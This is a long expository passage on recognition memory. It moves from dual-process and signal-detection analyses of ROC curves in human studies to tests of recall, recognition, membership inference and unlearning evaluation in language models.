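Since the fit of the curve alone couldn't decide the matter, Yonelinas estimated recollection in another way and used it to predict the curve. His first experiment had six participants, including himself. They studied two lists of words, one straight after the other, and then had to say whether each test word came from a particular list. For a word from List 1, both familiarity and recollection lead to a yes when the question is about List 1. When the question is about List 2, familiarity still leads to a yes, but anyone who recollects the word's real list will say no. Subtracting the rate of wrong yeses from the rate of right ones therefore gives an estimate of $R$. (Larry Jacoby, who developed this method, called it the process dissociation procedure.)

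With lists of 10 words, people said yes to 78% of words when asked about the right list and to 22% when asked about the wrong one, so $R$ was 0.56. With lists of 30 words, the figures were 70% and 30%, and $R$ was 0.40. Estimated familiarity was the same for both lengths. Yonelinas used these numbers to predict slopes of 0.64 for the short lists and 0.76 for the long ones, and the measured slopes were 0.57 and 0.74. In another experiment, 16 students studied word pairs for either one or three seconds. The longer study time raised both recollection and familiarity but barely changed the slope (0.79 and 0.80), as the model also predicts.

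These predictions are impressive, but the estimates and the curve came from the same responses. The predicted curve therefore had to pass through the ordinary yes/no point, and only its shape could have been wrong. The method also assumes that recollection and familiarity are independent. Still, the results rule out any model in which a single number describes memory, because list length changed both the height and the slope of the curve, while study time changed only the height.

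The dual-process model does best in tests where familiarity is no help. Suppose people study pairs of words and then try to tell the original pairs from rearranged ones. Every word is familiar, so they have to recollect which words went together. If familiarity contributes nothing, $d'$ is zero and the formula becomes $H = R + (1-R)F$, which gives a straight line on the ordinary plot and a clear U shape in $z$ values. The unequal-variance model still predicts a curve on the ordinary plot and a straight line in $z$ values. Yonelinas and colleagues report that such tests produce nearly straight ROCs with a marked U in $z$ values. *Recognition memory for source and occurrence* (Quamme, Frederick and colleagues, 2002) likewise describes earlier studies in which the models did about equally well on ordinary old/new tests, but the dual-process model did significantly better when people had to tell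 apart two equally familiar sources.

Ordinary tests also produce exceptions. Howard, Bessette-Symons and colleagues (2006), in *Aging Selectively Impairs Recollection in Recognition Memory for Pictures*, tested young and older adults and found that the dual-process model fitted both groups' data better. Both groups' curves were also visibly bent when plotted in $z$ values.

Yonelinas and colleagues also cite evidence other than ROC curves, from conditions that affect one process more than the other. Making people answer quickly, or dividing their attention during the test, lowers estimates of recollection but has little effect on familiarity. *Recollection and familiarity deficits in amnesia* found a large loss of recollection in people with amnesia and a smaller but consistent loss of familiarity. That study calculated the losses with the dual-process model, so its support for the distinction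 depends on how far one accepts the model.

### The case for one scale of strength

John Wixted defended the unequal-variance model in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007). He accepted that both models describe ROC curves accurately, but argued that studies comparing them directly mostly favour signal detection. He and Vincent Stretch had already argued, in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments* (2004), that people may combine recollection and familiarity in every decision instead of relying on one or the other. People could then compare the combined total with a criterion, as the unequal-variance model describes. The model is therefore compatible with two processes, and a good fit doesn't show that there's only one.

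On this view, the main disagreement is whether recollection is all-or-none. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* argues that it comes in degrees, as familiarity does. Yonelinas and colleagues now describe their model as overly simple, and some of their later versions let recollected memories vary in strength. This change makes the model more realistic but harder to distinguish from its rival by the shape of an ROC curve.

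The unequal-variance model doesn't explain why studying words should make their strengths more varied. One natural explanation is *encoding variability*, which means that studying adds more strength to some words than to others, because people pay more attention to some of them. If the added strength is independent of the strength a word already had, the variances add. To raise the standard deviation from 1 to 1.25, the added strength would need a standard deviation of 0.75, because $1^2 + 0.75^2 = 1.25^2$.

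Koen and Yonelinas tested this in 2010. People studied words either for 2.5 seconds each or for a mixture of 1 and 4 seconds, and the mixture didn't make the old words any more variable. Critics replied that mixing two fixed times produces two overlapping groups of words, not the single wide normal distribution that the hypothesis describes. So in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory* (2020), Spanton and Berry drew the study times from a normal distribution. They varied the timing of a distracting task in a second experiment and the spread of word frequencies in a third. None of the three experiments made the old words more variable.

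This is a problem for the encoding explanation but doesn't refute it, and it is even less of a problem for the model, which doesn't depend on that explanation. Spanton and Berry's changes had only weak effects on recognition, so perhaps they didn't vary the encoding enough. An experiment by Koen, Yonelinas and two colleagues is harder to explain. It changed only the conditions at the test, such as how fast people had to answer, and this altered the estimated spread of old words even though encoding was already over. *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength* concludes from this that encoding variability may contribute to the spread but can't be the only cause.

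Pratte and Rouder (2012) also challenged the dual-process evidence that recollection and familiarity vary independently. They ran three experiments with conditions chosen to separate the two as much as possible, and used a version of Yonelinas's model that avoids averaging over people or words. The two estimates rose and fell together, and Pratte and Rouder concluded that a single process driving both was the simpler account.

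Yonelinas's group has recently extended the approach to working memory. In *Memory's double take*, Norris and Yonelinas (2026) showed people five coloured squares and then, after a brief delay, another five. People had to detect whether any square had changed shade in one test, and whether any had stayed the same in the other. The model predicts that the curves for the two tests will lean in opposite directions, because recollecting a change should cut false alarms, while recollecting a repetition should add hits. The curves fit this prediction, and in a second experiment with 28 people, the estimates agreed with what people reported about their own experience.

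Hawkins, Venezia and colleagues (2024), in *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*, did similar work with sounds. Both processes contributed to memory for ordinary tones, but recollection disappeared from the estimates when the tones were brief and masked by noise. However, they note that the unequal-variance model produces very similar curves and generally supports similar conclusions. A conference abstract, *Variable Stimuli and Tests Generate Variable Confidence*, makes the more serious criticism that the dual-process model misclassifies variation between trials as recollection. If some colours are easier to remember, people will be very confident on some trials and hesitant on others, and the model will attribute much of that confidence to recollection.

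### Asking people whether they remember or just know

An obvious alternative is to ask. In 1985 Endel Tulving introduced the *remember/know* procedure, in which people who call an item old also say whether they remember something specific about studying it or just know that it was there. The share of "remember" answers estimates recollection. The share of "know" answers underestimates familiarity, because an item can be familiar and recollected at once and people are then supposed to answer "remember". Researchers who assume that the two processes are independent correct for this by dividing:

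$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{P(\text{know})}{1 - P(\text{remember})}.$$

If someone says "remember" to 30% of the old words and "know" to 35%, familiarity is $0.35/0.70 = 0.50$. These are the values from the dual-process example with a criterion of 1.

The standard objection is that "remember" may just mean "very sure". *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* describes this view, in which people place two criteria on a single scale of memory strength. They say "remember" when a word's strength is above the higher criterion and "know" when it is between the two. The unequal-variance model from the earlier example can produce almost the same answers this way. With criteria at 1 and 2.36, people would say "remember" to 30% of the old words and about 1% of the new ones, and "know" to about 38% of the old words. So the percentages alone can't show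 that the two answers come from different processes.

A crossover would be more convincing evidence of two processes. Gardiner and Java (1990) reported that people gave more "remember" than "know" answers to old words and the reverse for old nonwords, while answers to new items were about the same for both. Neither a general difference in strength nor a change of criterion easily explains this pattern. But Haaf, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the remember–know task*, couldn't reproduce the crossover in three experiments with more people and more items, and found their data more consistent with a single process. This takes away some of the best evidence from the remember–know procedure, although one failed replication doesn't discredit every other study that uses it.

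*Different definitions of the nonrecollection-based response option(s)* found that changing only the descriptions of the other response options could also change how often people said "remember". People who say they only "know" an item can still identify where it came from more often than chance, so "know" isn't a pure measure of familiarity either.

Asking for confidence ratings as well may help, because the experimenter can then compare "remember" and "know" answers given with equal confidence. According to *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*, four studies that did this seemed to find a sharper difference in brain activity between the two kinds of answer, but there were too few for a formal comparison. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* also cautions that two different experiences, such as remembering the butcher's shop and merely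 finding his face familiar, don't have to come from two different processes.

### How much the shape can establish

ROC curves separate sensitivity from caution much better than a single hit rate does. Their shapes also give good reason to reject the equal-variance model for most recognition tests. Inferring a particular process from a curve's shape is much less secure, because other causes can produce the same shape.

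In *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* (Laming, 2021), 33 participants studied 1,000 pictures and took ten tests over about four months, rating each picture on a six-step scale. The ROC curves were lopsided at first and became less so with time. A supporter of the dual-process model could say that recollection had faded and left familiarity behind. Laming instead assumes that people either retrieve a matching image or don't. If they always answered "definitely old" when they retrieved one, the curve would be a straight line. He argues that it bends because people judge each picture relative to the previous one, which spreads the recognized pictures over several ratings. Yonelinas takes the same bend as a sign of familiarity.

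People's criterion may also vary from word to word. In *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, Benjamin, Diaz and Wee argue that the standard theory is wrong to assume it stays fixed. Suppose old words have a standard deviation of 1.25, which should give a slope of 0.80 with a fixed criterion. If the criterion also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the slope rises to about 0.88, even though memory is unchanged.

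Comparing how well the models fit doesn't avoid these problems. Broers and Busch (2020), in *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity*, note that the unequal-variance model can fit a wider range of curves, which gives it an advantage before anyone collects data. It is also a mistake to treat $R$ as a direct measurement of recollection, because the dual-process model will return a value of $R$ above zero for any curve that is lopsided in the usual direction, whether or not the person recollected anything.

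The curve's shape is therefore most informative when a theory predicts it in advance from some other measure, or when the test makes familiarity useless. The best results for the dual-process model come from these two cases, and they make it likely that recollection contributes something that a single fixed amount of added strength can't. They don't establish that recollection is all-or-none, or that an ordinary old/new test can measure how much of it occurred. If an experimenter needs to know whether someone recollected a word, it's safer to ask for a detail that can be checked, such as which list the word was on, though a correct answer may still be a guess.

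## Do models that have had nothing removed recognize facts they cannot recall?

Ordinary language models also fail to produce facts that they get right on other tests. So if an unlearned model can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, unlearning may not be the reason. Before attributing such failures to a removal method, a developer needs to know how often they happen without it. Several studies have measured this in models that had not undergone unlearning. The main difficulty in all of them is distinguishing stored knowledge from good guessing.

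### Facts that come out in one context but not another

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test whether the model stores the fact. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia text from just before Paterson's name. In the other, it sees the same text followed by a question asking for the name. Another four are free-response questions without the text. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, with one formal and one casual wording in each pair. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

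Each model answered each question eight times, and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. If $g(q)$ is the share of right answers to question $q$, then

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5,$$

where $E_f$ contains the two questions with the Wikipedia text and $Q_f$ the four free-response questions without it. One success is enough for encoding because a model could hardly continue the passage with Paterson's name if it stored nothing about him, whereas a failure may only mean that it continued the sentence in some other sensible way. Knowing a fact should be more robust than that. Someone who knows who founded Love and Money can answer whichever way round you ask, so the model has to pass all four questions.

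The strongest models in the study, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts. But when they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. When they could "think" by writing out intermediate text before answering, they still failed on 11–12%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model with a 0.9 chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but all of four only 66% of the time, even though the questions are equally hard. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Still, the figures don't mean that these models fail a quarter to a third of ordinary questions about facts they store.

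The same problem affects a result about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. They may well be right, but a lower chance of passing each question could produce a similar pattern. Lowering that chance from 0.96 to 0.89 would barely change the chance of passing at least one of two questions, but it would cut the chance of passing all four from 85% to 63%.

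Comparing the two directions of a question avoids this, because each direction has two wordings and the model has to pass both. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the Wikipedia text (from the band to Paterson) and 74% when it ran the other way. Almost all the models showed this difference. On the multiple-choice versions, the reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues argue that the difficulty with reverse questions, known as the *reversal curse*, is a recall problem, since the models recognize the answer when they see it. Researchers had often taken it as a sign that models learn a link in only one direction.

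That argument depends on the wrong options being equally hard to rule out in both directions. For the question about Paterson's band, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions Friends Again as the other members' former band, so anyone can rule it out. If many reverse questions make a wrong option this easy to rule out, multiple-choice scores on those questions would overstate what the models recognize.

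In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they didn't encode. This gap suggests that thinking doesn't mainly work by reasoning from other facts, since you'd then expect it to help more with facts the model doesn't store. Models can sometimes reach an answer that way, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out. Thinking also made these models right more consistently over the eight attempts, so it did more than make their guesses more varied.

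### Words that models recognize but don't produce

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, used a stricter standard for failure. They gave six models the definitions of 2,406 words (1,503 English and 903 Chinese) and asked for each word. A model had 21 attempts per word, one taking the most probable token at each step and 20 sampled at random. It failed only if no attempt contained an acceptable answer. Failing all 21 doesn't prove that the model could never produce the word, because a word with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all 20 about 12% of the time.

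The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. Many of the words were rare, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday vocabulary. Xia and colleagues then gave the models each definition with four words to choose from, in four different orders. They counted a word as recognized if the model chose it in at least three orders, and as unrecognized if the model chose it in at most one. Among the failures, recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. One definition described a belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times, but chose the correct word, "unilateralism", in all four orders when given the options.

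However, a model could pass this test by inferring which of the four words best fits the definition. To measure this, Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a *decoy*, a real word that fitted the definition fairly well but was wrong, and kept the other three options. The models still consistently chose the decoy for 28–41% of the items. By comparison, a model that picked a word at random and kept choosing it however the options were ordered would pass the recognition test about 24% of the time. So consistently choosing a word doesn't show that the model had already linked it to the definition.

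When the right word was back among the options, the models chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. This margin is an upper limit on the share of recognition that comes from stored knowledge. The right word also fits the definition better than the decoy does, so a model using inference alone would still favour it.

Stricter tests lowered the ratios. With wrong options that were closer in meaning, recognized failures outnumbered unrecognized ones by 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. On four of the models, Xia and colleagues also required a correct definition when the model saw the word by itself, which lowered the ratios to 3.9 and 1.7. When they instead counted a word as unrecognized if the model failed either test or gave an ambiguous result, the English ratio fell to 1.7 to 1 and the Chinese ratio reversed, to 0.65 to 1. In English, recognized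 failures still outnumbered unrecognized ones under every version of the test, but the Chinese result depended on how strict the test was.

### What a first letter brings back

Tulving and Pearlstone found that category names helped students recall words they had otherwise missed. Xia and colleagues tested a similar kind of cue on words that models had failed to produce in 21 attempts. They told the model the first letter of the English word, or the first character of the Chinese one, and sampled 20 more answers. Some words would have appeared with more attempts even without the cue, so they also ran a *matched retry*, which repeated the original question 20 times.

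| What the model receives after 21 failures | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. "Unilateralism", which had not appeared once before, appeared in all 20 samples when the letter "u" was given as a cue. Without any cue, asking the models to reason step by step added about 31 points in English and 6 in Chinese compared with the same number of plain retries.

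Little of the letter's benefit probably came from showing the models which of several good answers the experimenters wanted. Three people checked the 640 English definitions, and for 330 of them a majority agreed that only one word fit. The letter helped just as much on those 330.

The cue also helped the models produce many words that they hadn't recognized. In English, they produced 49% of these, compared with 63% of the words they had recognized. In Chinese, the figures were 25% and 36%. The English figure for unrecognized words comes from only 159 cases, but it suggests that failing a multiple-choice test isn't good evidence that the knowledge is absent either.

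It's harder to say how the cue works. The model might retrieve a word it had already linked to the definition, or it might search through words beginning with "u" until one fits. Xia and colleagues tried to separate the two by writing definitions for made-up words and giving the first letter or character. The models produced the intended made-up word only once in almost 3,200 cases, so they weren't just assembling strings that began the right way. However, the prompt asked for a real word, so a search through real words would give the same result.

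They also gave the models the first letter of a decoy. In English, the models then produced the decoy for 14–21% of definitions, whereas they produced the right word for 53–73% of the same definitions when given its first letter. Some of that difference arose because the right word fitted the definition better. When the decoy and the right word fitted equally well, the English models still produced the right word more often, by 62% to 33%. That comparison used 44 definitions, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 percentage points. In Chinese there was almost no difference. There is therefore some evidence that the models retrieve a particular word in English, but none that they do in Chinese.

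This may not matter much for a study of vocabulary, since a search can only find a word the model stores. It matters more for unlearning, which usually targets a link between things the model will still know about separately. A model that has lost the fact about the Boardwalk still knows that Oasis is a band. If someone tells it that the answer begins with "O", it might guess Oasis just because few other famous British bands fit.

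Evidence about facts is mixed. Xia and colleagues repeated their test with 300 questions about capital cities, chemical elements and multiplication. Given the correct cue, the models produced just 2.0% of the answers that they had recognized but not produced before, hardly more than the 1.3% with a wrong cue. But Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that cues had a large effect on trivia and other factual questions. They started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer, usually a few characters in English, instead of giving a hint in the prompt. They looked only at answers of at least two tokens, so that the cue was never the whole answer. Across 16 models, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token made the models less accurate.

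Sok and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected error doesn't by itself show that the model had encoded the fact, since the cue token carries information about the answer. They therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones that belonged to the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently. This is better evidence of stored knowledge, because a model that was only guessing would have continued both with equal confidence. The models could also answer most of the corrected questions without the cue, by reasoning.

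### Models can't reliably say what they've forgotten

People who can't recall a word can often tell that it is on the tip of their tongue. After a model answered wrongly, Xia and colleagues let it give the word, say that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or say that it didn't know it. If these reports were informative, models should have claimed more often to know the words they could recognize than the words they couldn't. The odds of that claim were almost the same for both (an odds ratio of 1.06, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.50).

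How often a model made such claims depended mostly on its family. When Xia and colleagues asked 14 models the question in a fresh conversation, the number of English words that a model claimed to know but couldn't retrieve ranged from 4 to 1,468, while the number it had recognized but failed to produce ranged only from 132 to 521.

The models' stated confidence, from 0 to 100, was also nearly useless for predicting whether they would produce a word. The probability that a model assigned to its own answer being correct did much better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 to 0.84, but it didn't distinguish the words a model failed to produce but could recognize from those it could neither produce nor recognize. An evaluator can't settle whether a model has lost something by asking it, even if the model has no reason to mislead anyone.

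### Right answers that rank first but never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that doesn't reach the output at all. They measure knowledge by whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Given some way $S$ of scoring answers, a model's knowledge on a question is

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{right}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

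This is essentially the accuracy on a two-option forced-choice test, calculated separately for each question.

The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, which label an artist recorded for and who wrote a book. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then scored every candidate answer in four ways. Three used the model's output probabilities: the chance of generating the answer, the same chance adjusted for length, and the chance that the model would call the answer correct when asked to check it. The fourth used a probe that read the model's activations for the question and answer together.

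One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never generated "Volvo Buses", although it did generate "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues show how each method ranked two right answers against four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer ordered three pairs correctly, the best of the output-based scores ordered five, and the probe ordered all eight.

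The probe beat every output-based score for all three models and all four topics. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score's, ranging from 14% higher for Meta's Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 samples. Excluding questions where the model had produced the right answer in other words lowers this to 7.2%.

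Luck can't explain much of this. Based on the answer counts that Gekhman and colleagues report, the marriage questions seem to have had more than 200 different candidate answers each on average, so a random ranking would very rarely put the right one first.

The probe's training is a more serious concern. The probe learned from 2,000 other questions on the same four topics, while the output-based scores had no training. The researchers removed training questions that overlapped with the test. They also trained the probe on questions that the models had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one so that it would learn to judge answers instead of the difficulty of questions. The probe can't have simply learned to prefer answers that the model finds probable, because the model almost never generated the answers that the researchers added.

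The probe may, however, have partly learned to detect names written the way the question database writes them. Every right answer in the training set matched a database entry exactly, while the wrong answers were random samples from the model. In the test, the added right answer also came from the database and the wrong ones from the model. Including wrong names from the database would have checked for this. The result is still good evidence that models store some facts they almost never produce, but 9% may be too high.

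Multiple-choice tests can also miss knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained probes to identify the correct option from a model's activations, and the probes were consistently more accurate than the model's own choices. These probes benefited from training too, so the size of the difference is again hard to interpret.

### Checking against facts the model never saw

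The most direct way to measure guessing is to test models on facts that can't be in their training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They compared facts they had found in that data with news from after the models' release. They also turned the news questions into free-response questions and discarded any that at least one of three models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts. The remaining news facts were ones the models had not stored and could not produce.

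The models still chose the right option for 33–44% of these news questions, compared with 70–83% of questions about facts in the training data. If Ye and colleagues hadn't known what was in the data, many of the lucky guesses would have looked like recognition without recall. The news questions came from different sources than the others and may have been harder or easier to guess, so the difference between the two ranges may not reflect stored knowledge alone. But it's large enough that guessing is unlikely to explain all of it.

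Ye and colleagues also tested facts about things that appear exactly once in the training data. Probes scored 84% on these facts, while the models' own answers scored 54%. The gap may reflect stored knowledge that the models can't express, but it is smaller after allowing for the two scores' different baselines. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the probes scored 51–64% even on facts that the models had never seen. The gap also shrank in larger models.

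Models that have had nothing removed often fail to recall facts, though how often depends on the definition of failed recall and the questions. If an unlearned model can't produce a fact, the developer should check whether the base model could.

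## Have familiarity tests and ROC curves been used on models?

Researchers have used both, mostly to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. They can measure the probability a model assigns to a text and treat higher probability as greater familiarity, so the model doesn't have to answer "old" or "new" in words.

### Sentences a model has studied

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, ran a classic memory experiment on 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, all now small and dated. Orhan trained each model on 600 sentences from blog posts that were not in its earlier training data, then paired each studied sentence with an unstudied one (a *foil*) and measured the model's *loss* on both. Loss is the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens, so it is lower for text to which the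 model assigns a higher probability. Orhan counted a studied sentence as recognized if it had a lower loss than its foil. This is a two-option forced-choice test that uses loss in place of memory strength.

After a single exposure, almost all the models recognized nearly every sentence, which is better than people did in a similar experiment in 1967. Accuracy stayed very high when the foil differed by one word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation". Some of that accuracy may not come from memory, since a model that never saw the sentence could still pick the original wording as the more natural one. The main comparison avoids this problem because the sentences the model studied were chosen at random.

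The recall test gave the model the first half of a sentence to continue word for word. No model came close to perfect recall after one exposure, but most came close after three.

Orhan then kept training a model with 6 billion parameters on news sentences to see how long its memory of the blog sentences would last. Recall dropped steeply within about ten updates and then declined slowly, though it was still above chance after 100,000. Recognition declined much less. The difference was largest for sequences of random words. After about ten updates, the model continued these no better than chance but still assigned higher probability to the studied sequences than to new ones. Ordinary further training can therefore produce a model that fails a recall test but passes a recognition test, even when no one has tried to remove any knowledge.

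Later work has used old/new tests in which the model answers yes or no. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists of facts, such as who is in which place, then asked about studied pairs and new pairs made from the same parts. One experiment used invented objects and locations and varied how many studied pairs each one appeared in. When each appeared in only one pair, the hit rate was 97.0% and the false-alarm rate was 16.9%. When each appeared in 20 pairs, the rates were 98.8% and 52.5%. The model still recognized the studied pairs but accepted more new combinations of familiar parts, as you'd expect if something like familiarity drove its answers.

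Cao and colleagues also calculated a sensitivity index based on the unequal-variance model. In people, old items usually vary more than new ones. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse, with scores for new pairs spread two to four times as widely as those for old pairs. Psychologists developed their explanations for lopsided curves to fit the human pattern, so those explanations may not apply to the model. The experiment also put the lists in the prompt, so it tested how the model uses text it is given, whereas unlearning targets what the weights store.

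### Was this text in the training data?

In *membership inference*, privacy researchers try to determine whether a model was trained on a given text. This is an old/new test in which the training set is the study list, so flagging a training text is a hit and flagging any other text is a false alarm. The researcher, rather than the model, sets the criterion and can vary it to trace the whole ROC curve without confidence ratings.

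The simplest score is the loss itself. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a refinement called Min-K%, which looks only at the least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{x_i \in L_k(x)} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

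where $L_k(x)$ is the set of the $k\%$ least probable tokens in the text $x$ and $E$ is the number of tokens in that set. Shi and colleagues used $k = 20$. Suppose a ten-token sentence has two surprising tokens, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05. Its score is the average of their logarithms, about −3.8. If training on the sentence raised those probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the score would rise to about −2.0, even if the other eight tokens stayed the same.

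On Wikipedia articles about events from before and after the models' training, Min-K% had an average area under the curve of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a score based on the loss of the whole text. The 0.72 overstates how well Min-K% detects training data in general, because articles about different years also differ in what they describe. For most text that a large model saw during its original training, Min-K% does little better than chance, which is an area of 0.5. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports areas of 0.50 to 0.58 on Wikipedia text and 0.51 to 0.55 on biomedical papers, though 0.74 to 0.83 on text from GitHub.

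Min-K% works much better when a model has recently trained on a small set of texts several times, which is how many unlearning benchmarks prepare their base models. Shi and colleagues also found it informative about a version of Meta's Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They wrote 1,000 questions about the books with GPT-4 and picked out the 103 whose Min-K% score had barely changed during unlearning. On those, the model's answers contained on average 23% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 10% on the rest. The model still said, for example, that Hedwig is a white owl. An unchanged score was therefore some evidence that the model could still recall the answer. Without a reference model, it's unclear how much of the 23% is memory, since some answers are easy to guess, such as that the creature guarding a treasure is a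 dragon.

### Comparing the curve with a reference model's

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide that reference model in their MUSE benchmark. For its news task, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two sets of BBC articles, then applied eight methods to make it forget one of them, the *forget set*. They trained the reference model only on the other set. Neither model was trained on a third set, the *holdout set*. Because the articles were assigned to the sets at random, the forget and holdout sets should be about equally familiar to a model trained on neither.

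Lee and colleagues score each article with Min-K%, arranged so that a higher score means a less familiar text. The area under the curve is then the chance that a random forget-set article looks *less* familiar than a random holdout article. An area near 0 means that the model still finds the forget set more familiar, and an area near 1 means that it finds the forget set stranger than text it has never seen. The leakage score compares the unlearned model's area with the reference model's:

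$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The reference model's area was 0.47 rather than 0.5 because the two sets of articles differ slightly. An unlearned model with an area of 0.02 would score $(0.02 - 0.47)/0.47$, or about −96%, and one with an area of 0.98 would score about +109%. The scale runs from −100% to about +113%. The areas below are calculated from the published leakage scores. The last two columns show how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones on questions about each set.

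| Model | Leakage | Area | Forget-set answers | Retain-set answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −99.8% | 0.00 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the base model on the retain set | −96.1% | 0.02 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| Reference model | 0% | 0.47 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | +5.2% | 0.49 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | +108.1% | 0.98 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

After unlearning with gradient difference, the model answered questions on the removed articles about as well as a model never trained on them, but the familiarity test showed that it responded quite differently to those articles than to unseen ones. A free-response test alone would have made the forgetting look successful.

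Gradient ascent alone has almost the right area, but only because it left the model unable to answer anything, including questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. If a model assigns equally low probability to all text, the test can't distinguish the forget set from the holdout set, and the area will be close to 0.5. A good leakage score is therefore weak evidence of successful removal unless the model still works.

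Newer methods do better on this measure. *GROM* (2026) reports a leakage score of −3.8% on the same news task, while two older methods remained above 100%. But the score depends on how well Min-K% works on the chosen articles, and *EvoMU* (2026) notes that the score can vary a lot between random samples, so a gap of a few points between two methods may not reflect a real difference.

### Too unfamiliar is also a trace

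An area of 0.98 counts as a failure because the removed articles are much less familiar to the model than ordinary unseen articles. A language model can predict much of an unseen news article because it was trained on English text that included plenty of other news. When an unlearning method lowers the probability of a removed article, nothing makes it stop at the level of an unseen one. If it pushes the probability lower, anyone who can measure it can notice that it is abnormally low. Given one removed article and one unseen article, you could identify the removed one 98% of the time by choosing the less familiar of the two. With an area of 0.02, you could do equally well by choosing the more familiar one.

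Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that unlearning can make a string less probable than it would be if the model had never seen it. They trained Google's PaLM 2 on random strings of characters and then tried to make it forget them. After two passes of unlearning, the strings were hard to tell from ones the model had never seen. By the tenth pass, they were as easy to identify as before unlearning began. The researchers then tried to stop unlearning each string once its probability had fallen to the level in models that had never seen it, but the probability of many strings kept falling, probably because unlearning the others taught the model to treat all random strings as improbable.

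Whether abnormal unfamiliarity matters depends on why someone removed the text. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates privacy, which fails if someone can tell that the model once trained on an item, from efficacy, which fails if the item is still in the model. Suppose a hospital removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model. If the model then assigns the record an abnormally low probability, that could reveal that the patient was in the data, even if the model has lost every detail of the record. A developer removing dangerous knowledge might not mind such a trace. Still, abnormal unfamiliarity suggests that the method trained the model to avoid the text instead of making it like a model that never trained on it, so the facts may still be in the model.

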